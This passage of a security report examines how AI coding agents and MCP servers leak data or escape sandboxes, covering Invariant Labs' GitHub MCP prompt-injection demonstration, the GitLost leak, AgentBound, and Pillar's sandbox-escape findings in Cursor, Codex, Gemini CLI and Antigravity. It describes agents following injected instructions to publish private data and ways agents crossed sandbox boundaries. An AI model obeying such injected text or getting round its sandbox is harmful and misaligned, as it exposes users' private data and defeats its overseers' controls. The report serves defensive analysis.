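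Smalley calls this a network filtering flaw, and it counts as a break by Vercel's own standard. In August, Vercel (2026) had offered researchers up to $1 million in total for defeating the sandbox, and the qualifying results included getting data past the firewall without leaving the virtual machine. The firewall could be called faulty because Vercel intended it to keep data in and it failed to. But in Smalley's account, it correctly identified the destination as one on the permitted list, and the forbidden connection began at that destination. The case therefore resembles the server-side fetches that Anthropic blocked in Cowork.

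A bug in Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime is a clearer example of a faulty filter. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime did not properly enforce its network restrictions when the policy listed no allowed domains. An administrator who left the list empty to block everything could therefore get a sandbox that still had network access. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

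Anthropic could fix the runtime by correcting its own code and Cowork by writing a narrower rule. Vercel's leak is harder to fix because it comes from the behavior of the approved servers, which other companies may run. Hoffman called it "a very hard leak to patch" and said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because "it's unclear for them right now how it's going to be done."

The flaw was therefore still unfixed when Smalley's report appeared on October 13. Vercel did not immediately respond to her request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule that out, and Hoffman said it seemed to have existed for a long time. Companies that rely on the sandbox's allowlist to protect confidential data should ask Vercel whether it has since released a patch.

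### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic's engineers are right that allowing a domain grants every function reachable through it, at least when the filter checks only names. Suppose a company wants an agent to save reports in the company's account at a file-storage service, which lets customers list, read, write and delete files. Allowing the service's domain permits all four functions in any account for which the agent has a key, including a key supplied by an attacker. If the company restricts the agent only to writing, the agent can still write to the attacker's account. If it restricts the agent only to the company's account, the data stays with the company, but the agent can delete the company's files. The company has to restrict both the function and the account to permit only what it intended.

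Wildcards allow even more destinations. Vercel lets customers allow every hostname that ends in a given domain, which is convenient for services spread over many servers but also covers any matching hostname the service adds later.

A company can also limit when a sandbox has access. Tuttle recommends giving a sandbox access to a package registry while trusted setup runs, then removing that access before generated code starts. The sandbox might later get brief access to the destination where it must deliver its results. An agent that misbehaves after setup can't use the registry, although the registry itself is no safer.

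AIR's finding suggests that Anthropic's conclusion is too narrow. An allowlist entry also grants whatever the approved server will do in response to a connection, such as contacting a third server to process a certificate. A package proxy that fetches software on request can provide a similar indirect path. Administrators can read a service's documentation and decide which functions to allow, but they are unlikely to find a side effect like the one AIR used. Treating entries as grants of capability helps them remove unnecessary entries, but it can't assure them that the remaining ones permit only what they expect.

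### Restricting the account as well as the address

Anthropic could tie requests to a session token because it runs both the agent and the service that receives the files. A company that connects agents to another firm's service usually needs that firm's help to do the same.

Google Cloud offers such help through its organization restriction header. The company's proxy, at the boundary of the corporate network, adds the header to requests for Google Cloud. The header lists the permitted organizations, normally just the company's own, and Google's servers refuse access to resources outside them. The header shows that a request comes from a particular company's network and should stay within that company's accounts, which is information Anthropic's servers lacked in the Cowork case.

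This works only for traffic that passes through the proxy, which has to decrypt a request to add the header. It doesn't cover a laptop that connects from home without going through the corporate network, or an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud. The restriction also applies to employees, so if they need a partner's data, the company has to list the partner's organization, and an agent could then send data there too. Other cloud services need their own restrictions.

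Google also offers principal access boundaries, which limit the resources an identity can use. These suit an agent with its own identity better than one that uses its user's, because limiting the user's identity also limits the user. They would not by themselves stop an upload like the one from Cowork, because the company's boundary applies only to the company's identities, and an agent using an attacker's key acts under the attacker's.

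When a service has no account restriction, a sandbox can sometimes impose one by controlling the key. Vercel's firewall can add a company's key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, or replace an existing one. If an injected instruction tells the agent to send a file to a stranger's account, replacing the key should send the file to the company's account instead. The customer has to configure this for each domain, and it works only if the service takes the key from the header that the firewall replaces. A compromised agent can still send out any file it can read if it has a route, so Vercel's claim that "there's nothing to exfiltrate" applies only to the keys.

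Customers can also have Vercel's firewall forward selected requests to their own proxy, along with a token that identifies the sandbox. That proxy could check the account named in each request, even for a service that doesn't offer account restrictions itself. The customer would have to learn how each service identifies accounts, keep the checks up to date, and rely on another custom component.

Adding keys outside the sandbox creates a new danger, because the software that holds the real key can send it to the wrong place. This could happen in Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running coding agents. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes how an agent kit that a developer had approved once could later make Docker send the developer's real key to an attacker. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker recorded the approved domains but did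 not check the destination again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore change the destination without asking the developer for approval again. The logs did not show that Docker had added a key to the request, so the theft looked like normal activity.

The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30. SC Media advises users to upgrade, review the approvals they have already given, and replace their keys if they find suspicious activity.

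Even a perfect account restriction does not control who can read data in the permitted account. If an agent copies a confidential file into a folder the company has made public, outsiders can read the file even though the destination and the account are both permitted.

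## The GitHub MCP server: a leak through an authorised connection

GitHub is a service for storing and sharing code in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. One account often holds both private repositories, which only chosen people can read, and public ones, which anyone can read. A company's data can therefore become public without leaving its account. In May 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could get an agent to copy private data into a public repository through a connection the user had set up deliberately.

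### From an issue to a pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The researchers opened an issue containing instructions for an agent.

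The user then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent fetched them, which brought the stranger's text into its context. It followed the instructions in that text, read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) in the Pacman repository. Anyone could read the proposed text, which included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

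By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers think that developers who check each action can avoid the leak, but that many probably choose "always allow". Even an attentive user might have approved the reads, since coding agents routinely read repositories. The text of the pull request would have revealed the attack if the user had read it before approving the call.

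*MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), slightly exaggerates the case by presenting it as a real-world incident in which attackers planted malicious files. Invariant described a demonstration that used an issue, not files, on repositories the researchers had set up themselves. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible but doesn't show that it happened to anyone.

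### Why a sandbox would not have helped

The demonstrated attack would still have worked if the company had run the MCP server in a sandbox that had no access to the user's disk and could contact only GitHub. The private data was stored on GitHub, so the agent did not need the disk, and it both read and published the data through the one connection that the allowlist permitted. Network segmentation would also have failed, because the agent did not need to enter a second network zone. Restricting the agent to the company's own accounts would have failed too, because the same user owned the private and public repositories.

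heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server, which could reach private data because it used the user's account. The token was also valid, and the user was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so GitHub had no reason to refuse either request. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about sandboxes, which did not help because the agent itself was the privileged program.

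Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that harm can arise from "the composition of authorized actions rather than from any single action". A check that examines one request at a time will pass every step in this attack. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a note on Invariant's post, Willison recognized the attack as an example of the lethal trifecta, and a single MCP server supplied all three parts.

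### Three limits and their costs

If a developer has 12 private repositories and 3 public ones, an agent with a token for all 15 can carry data from any repository to any other, which makes 15 × 14 = 210 routes. Only 36 of them (12 × 3) lead from a private repository to a public one. Several limits would close those 36, but they differ in how many other routes they would also close.

The simplest fix is a token for one repository. According to GitHub's documentation, a fine-grained token can cover either selected repositories or all of them. With a token for the Pacman repository alone, the agent would still have read the malicious issue, but it would have had no private data to publish. This closes all 210 routes between repositories, including the useful ones. GitHub describes a ten-person team working on Aspire, a set of developer tools, that uses an agent to turn finished product changes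 into proposed documentation in another repository. A one-repository token would prevent the agent from doing this. The developer would also have to manage 15 tokens, and may be tempted to create one broad token instead.

Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* recommends giving the agent its own identity with only the roles its task requires, so that limits on the agent don't also restrict the employee.

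Invariant Labs preferred to limit each session to one repository. Its proposed rule stops the agent if a tool call names a different repository from earlier calls. In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent when it first tried to read a private repository. The developer can keep a broad token and use the agent on all 15 repositories, one per session. Invariant argued that tokens are too rigid for agents, though it also sells the product that enforces its rule.

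Within a session, the rule still closes all 210 routes, even those between two public repositories. A looser version would only stop a session from mixing public and private repositories. That leaves 138 routes open, 132 among the private repositories and 6 among the public ones. The developer could no longer have an agent read a public bug report and repair private code in the same session. Both versions also require that the agent carry nothing over between sessions. If it keeps notes in a shared memory, it could read a salary in one session and publish it in a later one.

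The narrowest limit forbids the agent from writing anything public after it has read anything private. It closes the 36 dangerous routes and leaves the other 174 open. Under this limit, the agent in the demonstration could have read the private repositories but could not have opened the pull request. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as writing public release notes from private development records. After one private read, the agent can't even fix a typo in a public file until a new session starts. The rule has to cover every way of publishing, because an agent that can also send email could still leak private data if only GitHub is checked.

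None of this protects the private repositories from damage. The narrowest rule restricts only publishing, so an injected instruction could still make an agent with a broad token alter private code.

### Who was at fault

Invariant Labs announced a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server", but said in the same post that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server. Invariant attributed the problem to the agent system as a whole.

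The attack succeeded partly because Claude 4 Opus followed an injection that the researchers called relatively simple. A more resistant model would have refused to publish the user's salary in a public repository. Few people would want that, so training could have anticipated this rule, even if, as Invariant argued, it cannot anticipate the security rules of every organization. Invariant also found that many ready-made injection detectors missed the attack, so a company could not simply have bought a better filter.

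Others blamed the breadth of the access. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum that borrows Invariant's title, calls the problem a design issue. Without finer control, the agent can use everything the user can, and the post predicts the same problem with connectors for email, calendars and customer records. The criticism is fair, since a token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak. But a developer who maintains public and private projects has ordinary reasons to want an agent to work on both.

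Shen and colleagues criticise MCP for not enforcing a boundary between instructions and data, but they propose isolating contexts in the harness. Even if the protocol marked all outside text as data, the model would still read it in the same context as the user's request.

GitHub could probably have helped more than Invariant acknowledged. Every call in the demonstration went through GitHub's MCP server, so the server could have compared the visibility of the repositories the agent had read with that of the repository it was about to change. GitHub later built a similar check for another product. A check in GitHub's server could not have covered data that leaves through another company's connector, which only the harness is in a position to control.

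### Lockdown mode and GitHub's other changes

GitHub (2025) made the first relevant change in August, when its hosted MCP server began blocking passwords, keys and other secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. The protection is free, and GitHub's documentation lists it as on by default. It would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, because neither looks like a password or key.

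In December, GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which hides text in public repositories unless its author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code directly. The mode does not affect private repositories. If the agent requests an outsider's issue, it gets an error. If it requests a discussion, the server leaves out the outsiders' comments. Had the mode been on, the malicious issue should not have reached the model.

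Users have to turn lockdown mode on, and many have a reason not to. Maintainers of public projects invite issues to hear from people who don't work on them. GitHub's documentation lists sorting issues, planning work from them and detecting spam as cases for leaving the mode off. The user in Invariant's demonstration wanted the agent to look through open issues, so the mode would have blocked much of that task along with the attack.

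The December release also began removing hidden text, such as invisible characters and concealed markup, from issues and pull requests by default. This helps against instructions a human reader can't see, but an attacker can still put instructions in visible text. Users can now also choose individual tools or run the server in read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request. In January, GitHub (2026) began automatically hiding tools that an older type of token has no permission to use. This reduces the number of possible actions but does not separate one repository from another.

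Lockdown mode itself had a bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) reports that when several people shared a server over HTTP, versions 0.22.0 through 1.1.1 used the first user's credentials to make the mode's access checks for every user. According to Docker Scout's *CVE 2026 48529*, a wrong result from these checks could let outsiders' text reach the model.

### GitLost: a leak from a read-only server

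By 2026 GitHub was running agents itself. Its Agentic Workflows feature lets a team describe a task in plain text, and an agent backed by Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out when an event occurs in a repository. In March, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described how a deceived agent could leak secrets through public issues, pull requests and comments. As a first defense, GitHub runs the agent in a dedicated container behind a firewall and lets it reach MCP servers only through a trusted gateway.

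On July 7, the security company Noma published a demonstration of a similar leak, named GitLost. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers disguised an issue in a public repository as a request from a sales executive. The agent read a private repository's README file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against such requests, but the researchers got past them. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) notes that the workflow started when someone assigned the issue, so no user had to prompt the agent.

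Unlike the 2025 demonstration, GitLost shows that putting an MCP server in read-only mode prevents a leak only if no other tool in the session can write. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the workflow used GitHub's own MCP server in read-only mode, and a separate component handled the agent's output. An administrator who inspected only the MCP server would have found that it couldn't publish anything.

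The dispute over who was at fault also resumed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the configuration, and GitHub's documentation partly supports this. By default, a workflow can read only its own repository and public ones, so somebody must have supplied extra credentials for the private one. But GitHub's documentation also presents this arrangement as the way to work across repositories. The Next Web reports that Noma had proposed a note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, and that GitHub had not added it.

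Judging by Anthropic's results for Opus 4.7, newer models resist injected instructions much better than Claude 4 Opus did. GitLost, a proof of concept, shows that agents on sale in 2026 could still fail in the same way, but not how often they would. Automation also removes the person who might have noticed the failure. Google Cloud warns that when an agent acts without approval, security depends entirely on how the agent is programmed, and that such an agent may combine its tools in malicious ways.

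### A rule for private-to-public flows

Agentic Workflows also has a filter that resembles lockdown mode but has more settings. It ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. In public repositories, GitHub now shows the agent only content from owners, members and collaborators, or content already merged into the project, unless the team chooses another level. Maintainers can let the agent see an outsider's issue by labeling it. This restores some of the usefulness lost in lockdown mode, but a person has to read the issue first.

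This filter controls what the agent reads, but not where the data goes afterwards. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The group's design also attaches secrecy labels to data to track where it came from. An agent may write only to a place whose label includes every tag in the agent's own label. A public repository has no tag for private data, so an agent cleared to read a private repository could not write to a public one. When the group published the design, the system recorded these labels but did not yet enforce the rule.

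Enforcement seems to have followed soon after. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged five days after the GitLost disclosure, refers to a default check on the visibility of the places an agent writes to. Teams must declare any flow of private data to public places that they want to allow. They can also exempt particular MCP servers or switch the protection off, but a stricter mode rejects the blanket exemption. The check is close to the rule against writing publicly after a private read, and teams like Aspire's can make exceptions for work that needs them.

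Private repositories still get no content filter by default, and GitHub treats everything in them as approved. If a support tool copies customers' messages into a private repository's issues, GitHub treats text from strangers as approved too. An agent that follows instructions in that text could damage private code without publishing anything.

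## AgentBound: permissions and sandboxes for MCP servers

A token can limit which repositories an agent reads on GitHub, but it doesn't limit what a local MCP server does to the computer, because the server runs with the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which many servers had far more access than they needed. It proposes that each server declare the permissions it needs, as Android apps do, and run in a container that enforces them. Products such as Cowork could use something like this, since Cowork's local servers now run outside its virtual machine.

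### From a list of permissions to a container

The list, called a manifest, is a short file that describes the server's purpose and names permissions from a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from published papers and matched each to Android permissions. They then dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone and added some that desktop programs need. The vocabulary covers files, network connections, system commands, devices such as the camera, and environment variables, settings that often contain keys.

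A manifest names only kinds of access. When the harness first starts the server, the user specifies what each kind covers, such as a particular folder for "read files" or a particular web address for "use the network". If the harness requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound aborts the run. Developers can put a fixed address in the manifest, but users have to approve anything that varies, such as the folder, every time.

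AgentBound then starts the server in a Docker container that has no access by default. It mounts the approved folders, sets the approved environment variables and configures a firewall to block all unapproved outbound traffic. The server's code doesn't have to change.

The researchers give the example of an agent that writes documentation for a software project. Its file server may read the project's folder but write only to its README file, and its web server may contact only a documentation website. Suppose an attacker adds instructions to a tool's description, telling the agent to erase each file it reads and send the contents to the attacker's site. The model may follow these instructions, but the file server can't change the code and the web server can't reach the attacker's site. The attacker could still get the README erased, because the file server needs permission to write to it.

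The user approves an exact address, but AgentBound looks up the IP addresses for its hostname and permits those. Unrelated websites often share an IP address, so the MCP server could presumably reach some sites the user never approved. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so a malicious installer might be able to send data out.

### How accurate are the generated manifests?

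Most existing servers have no manifest, so the researchers had language models write them. They chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in one directory and were able to download 296 of them. For each server, one model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which a second model merged. About 83% of the final manifests requested outgoing network access, 80% requested access to environment variables, 74% requested permission to read files and 49% requested permission to write them.

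The paper reports that the manifests were 80.9% accurate, but this figure is based on only 21 servers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and were left out of the calculation. The paper also reports a recall of 100%, because none of the developers reported a missing permission.

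In a closer check, two of the researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The models had left out 23 permissions and added 6 unnecessary ones, and 28 of the 48 generated manifests matched the researchers' versions exactly. The two sets agreed on 96.5% of 816 yes-or-no decisions about whether a server needed a permission. Agreement was high partly because a typical server needs only about three of the 17 permissions counted, so even an empty manifest would have scored roughly 80%.

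A missing permission stops part of the server from working until somebody adds it. An unnecessary permission is worse for security because an attacker can use it. These manifests also describe servers whose developers are presumably honest. A malicious developer could request more access, and the user would have to notice.

### The attacks that AgentBound stopped

The researchers first wrote a server that steals an SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

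In a further test with 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBound blocked nine of the attacks. One server was presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps but switched to a different address while running, and the firewall refused the connection. Another of the nine combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only the parts that used files or other system resources.

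Five attacks got past AgentBound. In one, the description of a server that tells the time included instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Both servers stayed within their permissions. A second attack exploited a flaw in how a server built its database queries, and AgentBound had to allow the connection because the server needed the database. Two attacks injected text into the model's context without accessing the host machine, and the last exploited a flaw in a server's logic.

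The testers wrote or checked the manifests themselves and approved the access, so the results show how well the container enforces a good manifest, but not whether an ordinary user would spot a bad one. The tests also covered only 14 servers, too few to estimate reliably how often AgentBound would stop attacks in practice.

AgentBound slows servers only slightly. In the researchers' tests, the container added between about 90 and 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each later operation. The repeated requests for approval may be a bigger drawback, given how quickly Claude Code's users tired of such requests. AgentBound is also vulnerable to any flaws in Docker and the host's kernel.

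### Secrets in a tool's output

A server with permission to read a file can return the file's contents to the model, which may pass them to another server. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by planting recognizable fake data in files, environment variables and tool arguments, then looking for it in the output the model would read. They got 35 of 100 MCP repositories to run. In a second round with more suitable arguments, 33 ran again and 12 returned some of the planted data.

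The method counts tools that only repeat their arguments, which may be harmless, so 12 is not a count of servers that leaked secrets. It can also miss data that a tool encrypts or compresses. Still, the servers didn't have to be malicious to return what they had read. AgentBound limits which files a server can include in its output, but it doesn't check the output.

### Tools that are dangerous together

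AgentBound gives permissions to a whole server, which may offer many tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the harm that tools can do in combination. In one example, a server had one tool that wrote files and another that ran commands but refused dangerous ones. The second tool checked the wording of a command but not the contents of any file that the command ran, so an agent could write a dangerous command to a file with the first tool and run that file with the second.

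Ordinary code analysis misses such chains because neither tool calls the other, and the model chooses the order while it works. The researchers had a language model suggest which tools could feed into each other, then used fixed rules to discard implausible chains. They scanned 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and got 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains.

These are unconfirmed reports, so the 31% doesn't mean that nearly a third of servers are vulnerable. Analysts tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced the harm in 124 cases, including 19 of 20 tool chains. They couldn't reproduce it when they ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of tools.

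The 19 chains came from nine of the 100 servers, and the true number is probably higher. With some of the scanner's filters switched off, the analysts confirmed eight more chains but also got many more false alarms. The study covers servers collected between April and July 2025. It includes only chains of up to four tools within one server, so it would not have found the attack in which the time server redirected another server's transfers.

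If a server's manifest includes writing files and running commands, AgentBound lets the server do both. But the commands run inside the container, where they can damage only the folders that the user has made writable. AgentBound would limit the damage from an attack that combines the two, but would not prevent the attack.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

Some servers log in to Slack once, when they start, and use that access for every request. Anyone who can reach such a server can read or post messages without having the Slack token, and Slack can't distinguish those requests from legitimate ones. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, March 2026) calls this "caller identity confusion". The server has permission from one user or agent and uses it on behalf of another.

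The researchers examined 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software traced the path from each tool request to any sensitive operation and looked for a check on the caller. Where the code was unclear, the software ran the tool to see whether the request succeeded. It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. The study's breakdown by popularity includes all 2,846 insecure servers but only about 5,400 servers in total, so the rate among those may be closer to 53%. Popular servers were no safer, as 43 of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were insecure.

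In manual checks, the detector's analysis of authorization missed 8 to 10% of cases and had a false positive rate of 4 to 5%. More importantly, an attacker can exploit the weakness only by reaching a server that a user has already authorized. A local server that the harness starts as a subprocess normally takes requests only from that harness, so it may not need to check its caller. The 46.4% therefore measures how common the weakness is in published code, not how many servers a stranger could exploit. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

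AgentBound has a permission for accepting incoming connections. Withholding it could prevent strangers from connecting to a single-user server, but a shared server needs it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sandbox can limit the harm without removing the cause. They recommend that developers tie each authorization to one caller's session and check it on every request.

### The database behind the server

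Even when the right person calls a server, the server's credentials may allow too much, as they did in the GitHub demonstration. AgentBound can control whether a server connects to a database, but not what the server does there.

*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the access specified in the setup instructions of 254 public database servers with what their code does. It sorted both into three levels of access, which were reading, writing and administration. In 207 cases (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher level than the code appeared to need. One server's instructions recommended an account with full control of the database, although its code only read three tables. The comparison leaves out queries that a server receives while running, so some servers may need more access than their code suggests.

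In a demonstration, the researchers gave administrative credentials to a server meant only for reading reports. Hostile text in the agent's context led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database allowed the deletion because the account had permission to delete tables.

A company could prevent this by giving each server its own database account with only the access it needs. Ma and colleagues call that a strong option but note that several servers often share an account. Their alternative, MAP, gives each server process a maximum level. A component on the host reads every outgoing query, works out the level the query requires and blocks it if that level exceeds the server's maximum. In tests covering 123 servers, MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

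MAP would have protected the table in the demonstration, but it doesn't restrict which tables a server may read, so a reporting server could still send the entire customer list to a deceived agent. The design also assumes that the server and the database run on the same machine, which rules out many databases that companies rent from cloud providers.

### Servers on other people's computers

Neither AgentBound nor MAP can confine a remote server. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers through internet search engines for security researchers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of these open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer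 system, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing a password. The researchers could fully test 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every one. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. In 96.6% of the tested servers, the flaws involved the feature that lets new client programs register automatically.

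The 119 servers aren't a representative sample. The researchers tested only servers that offered automatic registration, and they had to exclude 316 servers, which may well have been among the better protected, because of strict corporate access controls. The finding is more worrying for a company that plans to connect its agents to a publicly available server than for one that runs its own server behind such controls.

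Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf. When a company links its file storage to an agent through such a server, the server's operator gets continuing access to the files, and the company has to trust the operator to keep the credentials safe.

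## Coding agents: files that trusted programs run outside the sandbox

AgentBound can stop an MCP server from writing outside the folders its user has approved. This leaves a gap when the approved folder is a software project, because other programs on the developer's computer act on its files. The editor reads the project's settings, and Git, the version control system, can start helper programs named in its own settings. Package managers run installation scripts, and container services start containers on request. These programs usually run outside the agent's sandbox with the developer's full permissions.

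Suppose a developer asks an agent to make the editor run a project's tests automatically. The agent writes the command to a settings file, which is an ordinary and useful change. An agent deceived by a hostile README file can write a different command to the same file, using only its existing permission to write in that folder. The editor then runs that command outside the sandbox, with access to login keys and cloud credentials that the sandbox may have kept from the agent.

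In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) distinguish what an agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with the files it writes. Sandboxes mostly restrict the first two. They argue that an agent's blast radius also includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts."

### Seven findings in four products

Cohen and his co-authors work for the security company Pillar, which published the series in July 2026. Over several months, they tested the code editor Cursor, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and two Google products, the command-line agent Gemini CLI and the development environment Antigravity. They reported seven ways to cross the sandbox boundary. A prompt injection in a README, an issue or a code comment could start an attack.

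Four of the seven relied on project settings that work as programs, three of them in Cursor. In the first, Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, found and ran the project's copy of the Python interpreter, which the agent could have altered. In the second, Cursor ran hooks, which are commands that start automatically at set points in an agent's work, from a settings file the agent could write. In the third, Cursor's rules protected Git's data folder only under its usual name, but Git accepts other names. Cursor fixed all three. The fourth affected Antigravity, where the agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically, despite a setting called Secure Mode.

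Rules based on file names and paths are easy to get wrong. Anthropic describes a similar problem in Cowork: a link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the path.

The other Antigravity finding concerned its use of Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, with a denylist, which permits every action it doesn't specifically forbid. The researchers used operating-system features missing from the list to run code outside the sandbox. Whoever maintains such a list has to think of every dangerous feature in macOS. Omissions from an allowlist usually break something, so users notice and complain.

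Codex's command-line version had a list of "safe" commands that could run without approval. It recognized one Git command by name and treated it as only displaying information, but certain arguments could give the command side effects. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid the researchers a bounty for a high-severity bug. Checking the whole command would be more accurate than checking its name, but the check would also have to account for the settings that Git reads when it starts.

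### One Docker finding, three verdicts

The seventh finding involved Docker Desktop, a program that runs containers on a developer's computer. Its background service accepts requests through a socket, a connection point on the same machine. The sandbox restricts the agent's own process but not what Docker does for it, so an agent that can reach the socket may be able to get Docker to open the developer's home folder.

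Lisichkin (2026) demonstrated this against Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*. All three sandboxes denied access by default, avoiding Antigravity's mistake. He sent nearly the same report to each team. Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's overview lists the finding as fixed, but only Cursor has fixed it.

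OpenAI's reason was that Codex denies access to local sockets unless the user's settings allow it. The demonstration also required network access, which users of Cursor, for example, had to turn on. These conditions make the flaw less urgent, though a developer who turns on network access to download a package probably doesn't expect that to give the agent access to the home folder.

The danger is well known. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) notes that Docker's documentation says only trusted users should control the Docker service, because it can share any folder on the computer with a container. In response to a similar security hole, a July change to AI-Jail, a sandboxing tool, turned Docker access off by default and added a warning for users who turn it on.

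### Google's reasons for downgrading two reports

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would have to trick the developer directly, or the developer would have to trust a repository containing injected instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. It also says that three vendors patched their flaws, but the four products come from only three companies, including Google.

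A flaw that needs the victim's cooperation deserves a lower rating than one that works on any computer, but developers routinely open other people's repositories and ask agents to read unfamiliar code. Pillar replied with much the same argument.

Google Cloud has itself published evidence that persuading a developer to open a hostile project isn't difficult. Its researchers examined a malicious editor task file, distributed as part of a coding challenge, that could download and run an attacker's code when a developer opened the folder. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days, and Google linked it to a known threat actor. The file arrived ready-made, so the case doesn't show that anybody has exploited Antigravity, but it does show that attackers think this kind of persuasion can work.

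Getting an agent to follow the injected instructions may not be hard either. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) reports 4,176 test runs in which attackers' instructions reached coding agents through issues, and 79% of the attacks succeeded. That figure is for four kinds of attack combined. Some attacks told the agent to weaken the files that govern its own behavior, and others used disguised instructions to install malicious packages. The tests used GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models may do better.

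### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Pillar's attacks needed an agent to write the dangerous file, but in Claude Code, a file already in the project could be enough. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of project files that took effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The other two cases had the same structure.

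Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it parses or runs anything in the project's configuration. Delaying only the hooks would have been a smaller change, but Claude Code would still have processed a stranger's input before the user consented. Anthropic's engineers now advise others to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

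Consent still has a weakness, because the project can change after the user gives it. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Antunovic describes a February 2026 report that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all keep a folder marked as trusted in later sessions, and says that all three vendors closed the report without a fix. Forkast describes a related flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, that let an attacker get a harmless MCP configuration approved and then replace it. Asking for consent again in every session would soon produce the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed. It is probably better to ask again only when a file that can start a program has changed.

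### The file in the Downloads folder

An attacker who can hide an instruction in an agent's trusted configuration file doesn't have to deceive the agent again, because the instruction can keep working long after the session in which it was added. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) contrasts this persistence with earlier attacks on AI code editors, which typically had a single effect.

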